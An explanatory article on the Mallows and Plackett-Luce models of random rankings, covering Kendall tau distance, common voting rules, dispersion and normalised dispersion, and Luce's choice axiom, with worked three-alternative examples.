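# Mallows and Plackett-Luce models of random rankings, and why their dispersion is bounded away from zero

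## What is a ranking model, and how is the distance between rankings measured?

A ranking model gives a probability to every order in which a person might rank a set of alternatives. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual opinions into collective decisions, use such models to work out how often a voting method fails. The Mallows model, one of the two standard models, starts from a central ranking and makes other rankings less likely the further they are from it. The other, the Plackett-Luce model, gives each alternative a positive weight and fills the ranking from the top down, with heavier alternatives more likely to be chosen at each step. Both models have parameters that can be arbitrarily close to zero, and many theorems hold only if the parameters stay above some fixed positive number.

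### Rankings as random draws

Suppose three friends are choosing between a café (1), a noodle bar (2) and a pizzeria (3) for lunch. One ranks them 1, 2, 3, another 2, 1, 3, and the third 1, 3, 2. The second friend likes the café and the noodle bar about equally, and might well put the café first if asked again tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* uses a similar example, friends deciding where to go for dinner, to make the point that group choice is often no easier in small groups than in national elections.

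One reason to treat these votes as random is that there may be a right answer that voters see imperfectly. In 1785 Nicolas de Condorcet assumed that each juror judges a defendant correctly with the same probability, above one half, and that jurors err independently given the truth. The probability that the majority verdict is right then approaches 1 as the jury grows, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains. If the truth is a ranking instead of a verdict, each vote is a noisy copy of that ranking.

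The other reason does not assume a true ranking. Each friend has their own tastes, and the ranking they write down is an imperfect report of them. In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), every voter perceives the value of each alternative plus a random error, and ranks the alternatives by that sum. Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas (2022), in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited*, point to evidence that small shocks shift people's preferences, both in daily life and while someone is asking about them.

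Either way, the usual assumption is that the errors are independent across voters. The voters' underlying preferences can still be correlated, and *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) allows them to be correlated to any degree. For example, the assumption can hold for three friends who all love noodles, but it fails if they all read the same out-of-date menu, because then they share an error.

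### Profiles, histograms and the simplex

A ranking is a strict order of the alternatives. Of any two, one stands above the other, and if 1 stands above 2 and 2 above 3, then 1 stands above 3. There are m! rankings of m alternatives, so 6 for three alternatives, 24 for four and 3,628,800 for ten. A profile is the list of rankings that n voters cast, and its histogram counts how often each ranking occurs, without recording who cast it. If the six rankings are listed in the order 123, 132, 213, 231, 312, 321, the friends' rankings (123, 132 and 213) give the histogram (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). Xia uses these counts, while Flanigan and colleagues divide them by n to get proportions, here (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0). The histogram is enough to apply any voting rule that treats all voters alike.

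A probability distribution over rankings of m alternatives is a vector of m! non-negative numbers that add up to 1, one for each ranking. The set of all such vectors is a simplex. For two alternatives it is a line segment, and for three it is a five-dimensional body with six corners. At each corner, one ranking has probability 1. On the boundary, at least one ranking has probability 0, while in the interior every ranking has positive probability. The smallest coordinate of a distribution therefore measures how close it is to ruling out some ranking.

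A histogram of proportions is a point in the same simplex. If each voter draws from their own distribution, the expected histogram is the average of those distributions. When the number of voters n is large, the actual histogram is almost certainly close to this average, with a difference of order 1/√n.

Impartial culture is at the exact centre. It draws each voter's ranking independently and uniformly, so every ranking has probability 1/m!. It is easy to use because it has no parameters, but few people believe it describes an electorate. Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2024), in *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice*, call it "highly unrealistic". They collected 130 conference papers with experiments on ranked ballots and found that 16.2% used only impartial culture. Models with a noise parameter usually include it as the extreme case, where rankings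 are pure noise.

### The Kendall tau distance

We need a distance between rankings to say how large an error it is to mistake one for another. The usual choice is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of alternatives that the two rankings put in opposite order. Statisticians call these pairs discordant. For example, the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 have the pair {1, 2} in the same order but {1, 3} and {2, 3} in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 2.

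*On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (2024) instead defines the distance as the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring alternatives needed to turn one ranking into the other. The two definitions always give the same distance.

Swapping two neighbours reverses the order of that pair and no other, so each swap changes the number of discordant pairs by exactly one. If d pairs are discordant, turning one ranking into the other therefore takes at least d swaps. This many swaps is also enough. As long as the current ranking differs from the target, some two neighbours are discordant, because if every neighbouring pair were in the target's order, then by transitivity all pairs would be, and the rankings would be identical. Swapping discordant neighbours reduces the count by one, so d such swaps reach the target.

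The Kendall tau distance counts swaps of neighbouring items, although a footnote by Flanigan and colleagues mentions only the number of swaps required. If any two items could be swapped, exchanging the first and last would turn 1, 2, 3 into 3, 2, 1 in one swap, but the Kendall tau distance between those rankings is 3.

There are m(m−1)/2 pairs of alternatives, so the distance cannot exceed m(m−1)/2, and only the complete reversal of a ranking reaches it. That maximum is 3 for three alternatives, 6 for four and 45 for ten. Two rankings drawn uniformly at random disagree on half the pairs on average, which puts them m(m−1)/4 apart. For three alternatives the full list of distances from 1, 2, 3 is short:

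| Ranking | Discordant pairs | Distance from 1, 2, 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | none | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | {2, 3} | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | {1, 2}, {1, 3} | 2 |
| 3, 1, 2 | {1, 3}, {2, 3} | 2 |
| 3, 2, 1 | all three | 3 |

The six rankings of three items form a ring in which each step swaps two neighbouring items: 123, 132, 312, 321, 231, 213 and back to 123. The distance between any two rankings is the number of steps along the shorter way round.

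Counting pairs in this way does not account for where in the ranking a disagreement falls. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, give the example of a university league table, where swapping the top two may matter much more than swapping numbers 99 and 100. Kendall tau counts either swap as 1. Chen and Jagadish instead use a weighted version, adapted from Ravi Kumar and Sergei Vassilvitskii, in which lower positions count for less. With four alternatives and position weights 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their formula gives a distance of 1/4 for swapping the top two and 1/64 for swapping the bottom two. Kendall tau also does not depend on which alternatives change places, so swapping two near-identical restaurants counts as much as swapping two that have nothing in common. The theorems use the unweighted version despite these limits on what a model built on it can describe.

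### Majorities, cycles and voting rules

Alternative 1 beats alternative 2 by pairwise majority if more voters rank 1 above 2 than 2 above 1. If the numbers are equal, the two tie. An alternative that beats every other one is the Condorcet winner.

There may be no ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. If three voters have the rankings 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 1 and 3, 1, 2, then two of them put 1 above 2, two put 2 above 3, and two put 3 above 1. This is a Condorcet cycle, and the fact that such cycles can occur is known as Condorcet's paradox. Each of the three pairs can be ordered in two ways, which gives eight patterns. Six are the rankings in the table above, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A single voter's preferences cannot form a cycle because a ranking must be transitive, but majority preferences can.

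Five voting rules recur in the literature on noisy rankings. They give different results in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where 21 voters rank the alternatives A, B, C and D. Three voters rank them ABCD, five ACBD, seven BDCA and six CBDA.

| Rule | How it picks the winner | Result in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plurality | Most first places | A, with 8 |
| Borda | Most points, with m−1 for a first place, m−2 for a second, down to 0 for a last | B, with 44 against 38 for C |
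| Veto | Fewest last places | B and C tie, with none each |
| Minimax | For each alternative, take the largest number of voters who prefer some one rival to it; the smallest such number wins | C, with 10 against 11 for B |
| Kemeny | Find the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to all the votes; its top alternative wins | C, from the ranking CBDA |

A wins under plurality even though 13 of the 21 voters rank it last and it loses to each rival by 13 to 8. Minimax and Kemeny choose C because it is the Condorcet winner, and both rules always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one.

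The Kemeny result is easy to check because the total distance is a sum over pairs of items. Each pair adds the number of voters who disagree with the proposed ranking on that pair, so a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair minimizes the total. Here the majorities are consistent, with C over B over D over A, so CBDA reaches the minimum of 41 disagreements. When the majorities form a cycle, every ranking disagrees with at least one of them.

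All five rules return a three-way tie on the three-voter cycle, since nothing in that profile distinguishes one alternative from another. *Computing Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2024) separates irresolute rules, which may return several winners, from resolute ones, which always return one. A common way to make a rule resolute is to fix an order of the alternatives in advance and pick the tied alternative that comes first. This favours some alternatives over others, but some unfairness is sometimes unavoidable. Xia gives the smallest case, in which two voters rank two alternatives in opposite orders. Any rule that names a single winner there must favour either a voter or an alternative.

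Ties occupy very little of the simplex. With three alternatives, 1 and 2 tie when the shares of the rankings 123, 132 and 312 add up to exactly one half, and this equation defines a flat slice with zero volume. A large random electorate should rarely produce such a tie, provided the votes vary.

### Why stay away from zero?

The Mallows model violates this proviso when its noise parameter, the dispersion φ, is 0, because every voter returns their central ranking. If the central rankings form a profile with a tie or cycle, that tie or cycle is then certain to occur, however many voters there are. Theorems showing that such ties and cycles become rare therefore exclude φ = 0. Xia also excludes small positive values by restricting the dispersion to an interval that starts at a fixed positive number. He restricts the Plackett-Luce weights in the same way.

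Bounding the dispersion away from zero is harder to justify at first sight, since any positive dispersion already makes every ranking possible. Flanigan and colleagues add that very small probabilities may be the realistic case, because a small shock seldom reverses someone's opinion.

The perturbed culture, a simpler model, illustrates a problem that can arise near the end of a parameter's range. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025) defines it as a model in which each voter reports one fixed ranking with probability θ and a uniformly random one otherwise. As θ approaches 0, the votes become noisier and the model approaches impartial culture, in which every ranking is uniformly random. Under impartial culture with three alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches about 8.8% as the electorate grows. For any positive θ, however small,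 that probability goes to 0 instead. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) points out this contrast.

How quickly the probability of a cycle goes to 0 depends on θ. In the perturbed culture, the expected majority margin on every pair is a share θ of the n voters, while chance shifts the actual margin by a share of about 1/√n. Cycles therefore become rare only when n is well above 1/θ², which is 10,000 voters for θ = 0.01 and a million for θ = 0.001. The probability goes to 0 for any fixed positive θ as n grows, but no single number of voters is enough to make cycles rare for every positive θ.

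Why do theorems about noisy rankings under the Mallows and Plackett-Luce models exclude parameters arbitrarily close to zero, as well as zero itself, where the noise disappears?

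## How does dispersion control the Mallows model?

In the Mallows model, a ranking's probability is multiplied by the dispersion φ, a number between 0 and 1, for every pair of alternatives that it orders differently from the central ranking. At φ = 0.5, a ranking that differs on one pair (Kendall tau distance 1) is half as likely as the central ranking, and one that differs on two pairs (distance 2) is a quarter as likely.

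### Comparing pairs and starting over

The factor of φ comes from a hypothetical procedure for ranking alternatives. Lu and Boutilier (2014), in *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, trace this procedure to a 1957 paper by Colin Mallows. A judge compares every pair of alternatives separately, and each comparison independently agrees with the central ranking with probability p, where p is at least one half. If the results contain a cycle, the judge discards them all and starts again. The first set of comparisons without a cycle gives the judge's ranking.

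Write D for m(m−1)/2, the number of pairs. To produce a ranking at distance d from the central one, the judge has to get d pairs wrong and the other D − d right. The probability of this is

(1−p)^d × p^(D−d) = p^D × ((1−p)/p)^d.

The factor p^D is the same for every ranking, so only ((1−p)/p)^d affects how likely one ranking is compared with another. Writing φ for (1−p)/p, and dividing by a total so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the Mallows formula:

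P(r) = φ^d / Z.

Here d is the Kendall tau distance from the ranking r to the central ranking, and the normalising constant Z is the sum of φ^d over all m! rankings.

Suppose the central ranking for one of the three friends at lunch is café, noodle bar, pizzeria (1, 2, 3), and each comparison is right with probability 2/3. Then φ = 0.5, and the six rankings have these probabilities:

| Ranking | Distance d | Chance that one round of comparisons gives it | φ^d | Mallows probability |
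| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 8/27 | 1 | 0.381 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 4/27 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 4/27 | 0.5 | 0.190 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 2/27 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2/27 | 0.25 | 0.095 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3 | 1/27 | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Total | | 21/27 | 2.625 | 1 |

The remaining 6/27 is the probability that the comparisons form a cycle. The cycle 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 has one wrong comparison and probability 4/27. The opposite cycle has two wrong comparisons and probability 2/27. The friend therefore has to start again in two rounds out of nine on average.

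Condorcet thought of errors in this way before Mallows did, applying his assumption about jurors to voters who compare pairs of alternatives. *Use of Nonnull Models for Rank Statistics* traces the model itself back to Mann. Mallows also had a more general version, which Marden (2017) writes out in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*. Its second parameter can make a comparison more reliable the further apart the two alternatives are in the central ranking. Setting that parameter to 1 gives every pair the same p, which is the version people now call the Mallows model.

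### Drawing a ranking by repeated insertion

Starting over whenever the comparisons form a cycle is a very slow way to generate rankings. With ten alternatives and φ = 0.5, only about one round of comparisons in 280,000 avoids cycles. In 2004, Doignon and colleagues published a much faster method called repeated insertion. Lu and Boutilier's proof that it works also gives a simple formula for Z.

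The method takes the alternatives in the order of the central ranking and inserts them one at a time into a growing list. When the i-th alternative arrives, the list holds the i − 1 alternatives that the central ranking puts above it. Placing the newcomer at the bottom creates no discordant pairs. Placing it k places higher puts it above k alternatives that should be above it, which creates k discordant pairs. The method chooses this placement with probability

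φ^k / (1 + φ + φ² + … + φ^(i−1)).

Exactly one sequence of placements leads to each ranking, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of those placements. The numerators multiply to φ^d, because the discordant pairs from all the placements add up to d. The denominators do not depend on where any alternative went, so their product is the same for every ranking. The method therefore gives each ranking a probability proportional to φ^d, as the Mallows model requires, and the product of the denominators must be Z:

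Z = 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) × … × (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1)).

For three alternatives and φ = 0.5, this is 1 × 1.5 × 1.75 = 2.625, which matches the total in the table. The ranking 3, 1, 2, for example, results when alternative 2 goes below 1, with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3, and alternative 3 then goes above both, with probability 0.25/1.75 = 1/7. The product is 2/21, or about 0.095.

The formula replaces a sum of m! terms with a product of m factors. Lu and Boutilier show that the expected time to draw a sample grows only in proportion to m unless φ is close to 1, because most alternatives are inserted near the bottom of the current list.

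### Which pairs change places?

The probability p applies to a single comparison. Marden warns that the probability of the finished ranking having a pair in the right order can differ from p, because throwing away cycles can change the odds. In the example, 1 stands above 2 in the rankings 123, 132 and 312, whose probabilities add up to 0.667, which still equals p. But 1 stands above 3 in 123, 132 and 213, whose probabilities add up to 0.762.

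The two cycles explain the difference. Before the friend discards them, the comparison of 1 with 3 is right with probability 18/27 and wrong with probability 9/27. The likelier cycle, with probability 4/27, has this pair wrong, and the other, with probability 2/27, has it right. Discarding both leaves 16/27 against 5/27, so the pair is now right with probability 16/21. For the pair {1, 2}, the likelier cycle has the order right and the other has it wrong. The discarded cases therefore split two to one, like the rest, and the probability that this pair is right stays at 2/3.

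Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and Szörényi (2014), in *Preference-Based Rank Elicitation using Statistical Models*, give the general formula, which they credit to Mallows. If two alternatives are k places apart in the central ranking and φ is below 1, a random ranking keeps their order with probability

(k+1)/(1 − φ^(k+1)) − k/(1 − φ^k).

For neighbours (k = 1) this simplifies to 1/(1+φ), which is p. At φ = 0.5 the formula gives 2.667 − 2 = 0.667 for k = 1 and 3.429 − 2.667 = 0.762 for k = 2, as in the example. The probability rises to 0.838 for k = 3 and 0.992 for k = 9. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules* (2025) gives 1/(1+φ) as a voter's chance of ordering any given pair correctly. This holds for the separate comparisons, but in the finished ranking it holds only for neighbours and is too low for every other pair.

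So even though the judge is equally reliable on every pair, most of the mistakes in the finished ranking are between alternatives that are close together in the central ranking. The formula does not depend on the number of alternatives m either, so adding a tenth restaurant at the bottom of the central ranking does not change how often the first two swap places.

### From no noise to pure noise

At φ = 0 every comparison is right, and at φ = 1 every comparison is a coin toss, which gives impartial culture. In between, a larger φ moves probability away from the central ranking. With three alternatives:

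| φ | λ = −ln φ | p | Probability of the central ranking | Probability of its reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | infinite | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.909 | 0.819 | 0.0008 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.667 | 0.381 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.526 | 0.194 | 0.142 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The table includes λ because many papers write the model as P(r) = e^(−λd)/Z, which is the same distribution with λ = −ln φ. A large λ means little noise, and at λ = 0 every ranking is equally likely.

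Papers use the word "dispersion" for both numbers. *Rules, Choice, and Chance* (2026), which models how applicants rank schools, uses it for φ. So do *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), which writes φ as q, and *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, which writes φ as θ. But Hao and Austerweil's *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025) writes the probability as proportional to e^(−θd) and calls this θ the dispersion, although a larger θ concentrates the distribution more tightly. *Mallows Model with Learned Distance Metrics* (2025) calls β the "dispersion parameter", and higher values again mean more stable rankings.

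Confusing φ with λ reverses the condition in the theorems, because keeping φ above some φ_min keeps λ *below* −ln φ_min. A reader who took "dispersion bounded away from zero" to be about λ would rule out impartial culture and allow voters with no noise. The formula shows which convention is in use. Zero means no noise if the parameter is a number between 0 and 1 raised to the power d, but pure noise if the parameter multiplies d in an exponent.

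Papers also define p differently. Shah's *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* uses p for the probability of a correct comparison, as here, while Lu and Boutilier use it for the probability of an error. In Lu and Boutilier's notation, φ is p/(1−p).

### The least likely ranking

Since φ is at most 1, φ^d is smallest when d is largest. The least likely ranking is therefore the reversal of the central ranking, which has all D pairs discordant, and the minimum probability is

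ε = φ^D / Z.

The minimum probability, φ^D/Z, increases with φ, from 0 as φ approaches 0 to 1/m! at φ = 1. Since D = 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (m−1), we can split φ^D among the m factors of Z, pairing the i-th factor with φ^(i−1). The minimum probability is then the product, for i from 1 to m, of φ^(i−1)/(1 + φ + … + φ^(i−1)), which equals 1/(1 + 1/φ + … + 1/φ^(i−1)). Raising φ lowers 1/φ and its powers, so every fraction after the first increases, and so does the product.

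At φ = 0.5, the minimum probability of any ranking is 1/(1 × 3 × 7) = 1/21, or about 0.048, for three alternatives, and 1/(1 × 3 × 7 × 15 × 31) = 1/9,765, or about 0.0001, for five.

For a fixed number of alternatives, a lower bound on φ is equivalent to a lower bound on the probability of every ranking. If every voter's dispersion is at least φ_min, then every ranking has probability at least φ_min^D/Z(φ_min). This holds for any central ranking because the formula depends only on distances.

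The bound weakens quickly as alternatives are added. Flanigan and colleagues point out that the exponent of φ in the reversal's probability grows with the square of m. At φ = 0.5 and ten alternatives, the reversal has a probability of about 1 in 10^16. Some of this decline is unavoidable, because the least likely of 3,628,800 rankings cannot have a probability above 1 in 3,628,800, but most of it comes from φ.

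### The same φ with more alternatives

If we measure noise by the share of pairs that a voter puts in the wrong order, φ = 0.5 describes a different level of noise when voters rank three alternatives than when they rank a hundred.

Repeated insertion shows why. When the i-th alternative arrives, it moves up k places with probability proportional to φ^k, where k can be at most i − 1. For φ below 1, the average of k is

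φ/(1−φ) − iφ^i/(1−φ^i).

Each move of one place creates one discordant pair, so the expected distance from the central ranking is the sum of the average number of places each item moves. It equals mφ/(1−φ) minus the sum, over j from 1 to m, of jφ^j/(1−φ^j). Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy, in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, quote this formula from work by Diaconis and Ram.

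Each new alternative adds fewer than φ/(1−φ) discordant pairs on average, however long the list is. This bound equals 1 at φ = 0.5. The expected distance therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of alternatives, m, while the number of pairs grows with m². At φ = 0.5, the expected distance is 0.90 for three alternatives, against 1.5 for uniformly random rankings, 7.3 against 22.5 for ten, and 97 against 2,475 for a hundred. As a fraction of the uniform value, it falls from 0.60 to 0.32 to 0.04.

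This fraction is the normalised dispersion, written norm-φ:

norm-φ = expected distance / (m(m−1)/4).

Norm-φ is 0 when there is no noise and 1 under impartial culture, for any number of alternatives. An experimenter picks a value of norm-φ, and a program searches for the φ that produces it. Exactly one φ does, because the expected distance always increases with φ. *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (2021) introduced the idea in a slightly different form called rel-φ, which divides the expected distance by the maximum distance m(m−1)/2 and so equals half of norm-φ. *Expected Frequency Matrices of Elections* (2022) uses norm-φ itself, as does *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues, 2025) to generate some of its artificial elections.

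Keeping φ fixed and keeping norm-φ fixed lead to very different rankings as m grows:

| Alternatives m | norm-φ when φ = 0.5 | Chance that the top alternative stays first when φ = 0.5 | φ when norm-φ = 0.5 | Chance that the top alternative stays first when norm-φ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

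Boehmer and colleagues warn experimenters against using the same φ for different numbers of alternatives or drawing φ uniformly between 0 and 1, as many do. With a hundred alternatives, a uniform draw gives a norm-φ of 0.5 or more only about one time in twenty, so most of the simulated electorates consist of voters who nearly agree. To keep norm-φ constant as the number of alternatives m grows, φ has to approach 1, with 1 − φ equal to about c/m for some constant c. For norm-φ = 0.5, c is about 5.7.

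The table also shows that normalising does not keep everything constant. As m grows, the chance that the top alternative in the central ranking stays first approaches one half if φ is fixed at 0.5, but 0 if norm-φ is fixed at 0.5. Boehmer and colleagues prove a general trade-off for properties that change steadily with φ. If one version of the model can still produce the full range of values of a property as m grows, then all intermediate parameter values of the other version lead to the same limit. They suggest thinking of a fixed φ as adding each new alternative at the bottom of the central ranking, and of a fixed norm-φ as adding an alternative of random quality. So a fixed φ is reasonable if a city's worst restaurants join the list, but norm-φ makes more sense if the list is a random sample of restaurants.

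A theorem that requires φ to be at least 0.5 therefore requires different amounts of noise for different numbers of alternatives. A voter with φ = 0.5 gets 30% of pairs wrong on average with three alternatives but only 2% with a hundred, so the condition allows voters with almost no noise when there are many alternatives. Stating the condition in terms of norm-φ would fix this, but some rankings would still have tiny probabilities. With ten alternatives and norm-φ = 0.5, the reversal of the central ranking has a probability of about 1 in 10^12.

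## How do Plackett-Luce weights produce a ranking?

A voter in the Plackett-Luce model fills the ranking from the top down, at each step picking one of the remaining alternatives with probability proportional to its weight. The model has no central ranking and no dispersion parameter.

Suppose one of the three friends gives the café (1) weight 4, the noodle bar (2) weight 2 and the pizzeria (3) weight 1. The noodle bar comes first with probability 2/7. If it does, the café and the pizzeria remain, with weights 4 and 1, so the café comes second with probability 4/5. The ranking 2, 1, 3 therefore has probability 2/7 × 4/5 = 8/35, or about 0.229.

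For a ranking that lists the alternatives as a, b, c, …, y, z, the formula is

P = w_a/(w_a + w_b + … + w_z) × w_b/(w_b + w_c + … + w_z) × … × w_y/(w_y + w_z).

There are m − 1 factors for m alternatives, because the last place involves no choice.

Multiplying every weight by the same number does not change the probability of any ranking, since the number cancels in each fraction. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 describe the same voter as weights of 40, 20 and 10. *Preselection Bandits* (2019) points out that no amount of data can determine the weights until a convention fixes their scale. The usual convention makes them sum to 1, which gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 here. Each weight is then the probability that its alternative comes first. Theorems that bound the weights need such a convention, because "every weight is at least 0.1" has no meaning until the scale is fixed.

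### Pairs and shortlists

In the finished ranking, a stands above b with probability

w_a/(w_a + w_b).

When the voter picks either a or b, the odds between them are w_a to w_b, whatever else remains. This is the Bradley-Terry formula for pairwise comparisons, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo.

The same reasoning covers larger subsets. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (2017) notes that if we delete some alternatives from a Plackett-Luce ranking, the rest follow a Plackett-Luce model with their original weights. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) points out that the ranking of a shortlist therefore has the same distribution whether a voter ranks the shortlist directly or ranks everything and then crosses out the rest. In the Mallows model, the two distributions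 can differ. At φ = 0.5, the café beats the pizzeria with probability 0.762 if the noodle bar stands between them in the central ranking, but with probability 0.667 if the friend ranks only those two.

In a Plackett-Luce model, pairwise probabilities determine the whole distribution because they determine the ratios of the weights. This is not true of every distribution over rankings. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares a population in which all six rankings of three alternatives are equally common with one in which half the voters rank them 1, 2, 3 and the other half 3, 2, 1. Every pair is evenly split in both populations. A Plackett-Luce model can describe only the first, because evenly split pairs imply equal weights, which make all rankings equally likely.

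Plackett-Luce is easy to confuse with another model built on the same formula. Mallows also considered a judge who compares every pair with Bradley-Terry probabilities and starts again if the results contain a cycle. Marden gives the resulting distribution, which differs from Plackett-Luce. With weights 4, 2 and 1, this judge puts the café above the pizzeria with probability 0.865, compared with 0.8 under Plackett-Luce.

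### Luce's axiom and Plackett's horses

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the model in 1959 from an assumption about choice. His choice axiom concerns a set T of alternatives and a smaller set S inside it. Provided that any alternative in T could be preferred to any other, the axiom requires that

P(r is the favourite in T) = P(the favourite in T belongs to S) × P(r is the favourite in S).

For example, the friend picks the café from all three places with probability 4/7. The friend picks either the café or the noodle bar with probability 6/7 and, when choosing between just those two, picks the café with probability 2/3. The product of 6/7 and 2/3 is 4/7, as the axiom requires.

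Let T be the full set, and define the weight of r as the probability that r is the favourite in T. By Luce's choice axiom, the probability of choosing r from a subset S is the weight of r divided by the probability that the favourite in T belongs to S, which is the total weight of S. Yellott (1977) states in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that choice probabilities satisfy the axiom exactly when such weights exist, and that the weights are unique up to a constant factor.

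The axiom covers only single choices, so it does not by itself determine how people rank items. In *A new axiomatization of Luce's model of choice and ranking*, Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen obtain the Plackett-Luce family by combining the axiom with Luce's separate Ranking Postulate, under which people rank items by repeatedly choosing the best one remaining. *Choosing to Rank* (2018) likewise finds that repeated selection under any choice model that satisfies the axiom gives a Plackett-Luce distribution.

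Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, worked with rankings from the start and applied his results to voting data, among other things. Marden describes Plackett's version as a horse race. A horse's weight is its chance of winning, and its chance of coming second behind a given winner is its share of the remaining weight. This was the simplest in a series of models. In the next one, a horse's chance of coming second can depend on which horse won in a way that the weights do not determine. The last model in the series has m! − 1 parameters, enough to describe any distribution over rankings of m horses.

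Luce's axiom gives implausible probabilities when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter is equally likely to take the car or a blue bus, and the company adds a red bus that differs only in colour. The axiom keeps the odds between the car and the blue bus at one to one, so if the two buses are equally attractive, each of the three options gets probability 1/3. But a commuter who does not care about colour should still take the car half the time. Fang and colleagues mention this red bus–blue bus problem as a standard criticism, and add that people often use the axiom anyway because it keeps the mathematics tractable. In voting, the same problem means that a single Plackett-Luce distribution poorly describes a ballot with near-identical candidates.

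### Utilities plus Gumbel noise

Exactly the same Plackett-Luce probabilities result from giving each alternative a utility u = ln w, adding independent Gumbel noise to each utility, and ranking the alternatives by the sums. Gumbel noise is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

Yellott gives a short proof for the first choice, which he credits to Holman and Marley. Gumbel noise can be written as −ln Y, where Y has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The noisy utility is then ln w − ln Y = ln(w/Y), so the highest score belongs to the alternative with the smallest Y/w. Think of Y/w as a horse's finishing time. A horse with weight w is still running at time t with probability e^(−wt), and the probability that horse i finishes first is

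∫ w_i e^(−(w_1 + … + w_m)t) dt = w_i/(w_1 + … + w_m),

where t runs from 0 to infinity.

The rest of the ranking follows because exponential waiting times are memoryless. When the winner finishes, the time each other horse still needs has the same distribution as it had at the start. The race for second place is therefore a new race among the remaining horses, with the same weights.

Gumbel noise gives the same distribution of rankings whether the voter sorts one set of noisy utilities or draws new noise for every pick, which is not true of most other kinds of noise. Marden is inclined to call this "a bit of a fluke", although the lack of memory explains it fairly directly.

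Louis Thurstone, who proposed the idea of ranking by noisy impressions in 1927, used normally distributed noise. For pairs this hardly matters, and Luce himself published a table in which the two sets of predictions were almost identical. Yellott proved that with three or more alternatives, Gumbel noise is the only kind that satisfies the choice axiom exactly, if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every alternative. He also showed that a weaker requirement singles it out. Someone choosing between a coffee, a tea and a milk should be as likely to choose coffee if there are k identical cups of each. Within models of this type, that requirement already implies Gumbel noise, and with it the choice axiom. (The red bus problem arises because the company duplicates only one of the options.)

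### Comparison with Mallows

The weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 are a natural match for a Mallows model with central ranking 1, 2, 3 and φ = 0.5, because both models then give the three alternatives the same chances of coming first. Four of the six rankings have the same probability in both:

| Ranking | First pick, both models | Second pick, Plackett-Luce | Second pick, Mallows | Plackett-Luce probability | Mallows probability |
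| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4/7 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.381 | 0.381 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 4/7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2/7 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2/7 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 0.057 | 0.095 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1/7 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

The two models differ in what happens after the first choice. Marden shows that the Mallows model can also fill a ranking from the top, but each pick depends only on the order of the remaining alternatives in the central ranking. An alternative with k remaining alternatives above it is picked with probability proportional to φ^k. If the noodle bar comes first, the café and the pizzeria become neighbours in that order, and the café is picked next with probability 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3. In the Plackett-Luce model they keep their weights of 4 and 1, so the café is picked next with probability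 4/5. If the café or the pizzeria comes first, the models agree, because the remaining two were already neighbours and their weights are in the ratio two to one.

No other choice of weights would remove the discrepancy. Sturmfels and Welker (2011), in *Commutative Algebra of Statistical Ranking*, list equations that every Plackett-Luce distribution on three alternatives satisfies. One of them is

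P(123) × P(231) × P(312) = P(132) × P(213) × P(321).

In a Mallows model centred on 1, 2, 3, the distances on the left add up to 4 and those on the right to 5, so the right side is φ times the left side. The two sides are equal only if φ is 0 or 1, so a Mallows distribution on three alternatives with φ strictly between 0 and 1 is not a Plackett-Luce distribution.

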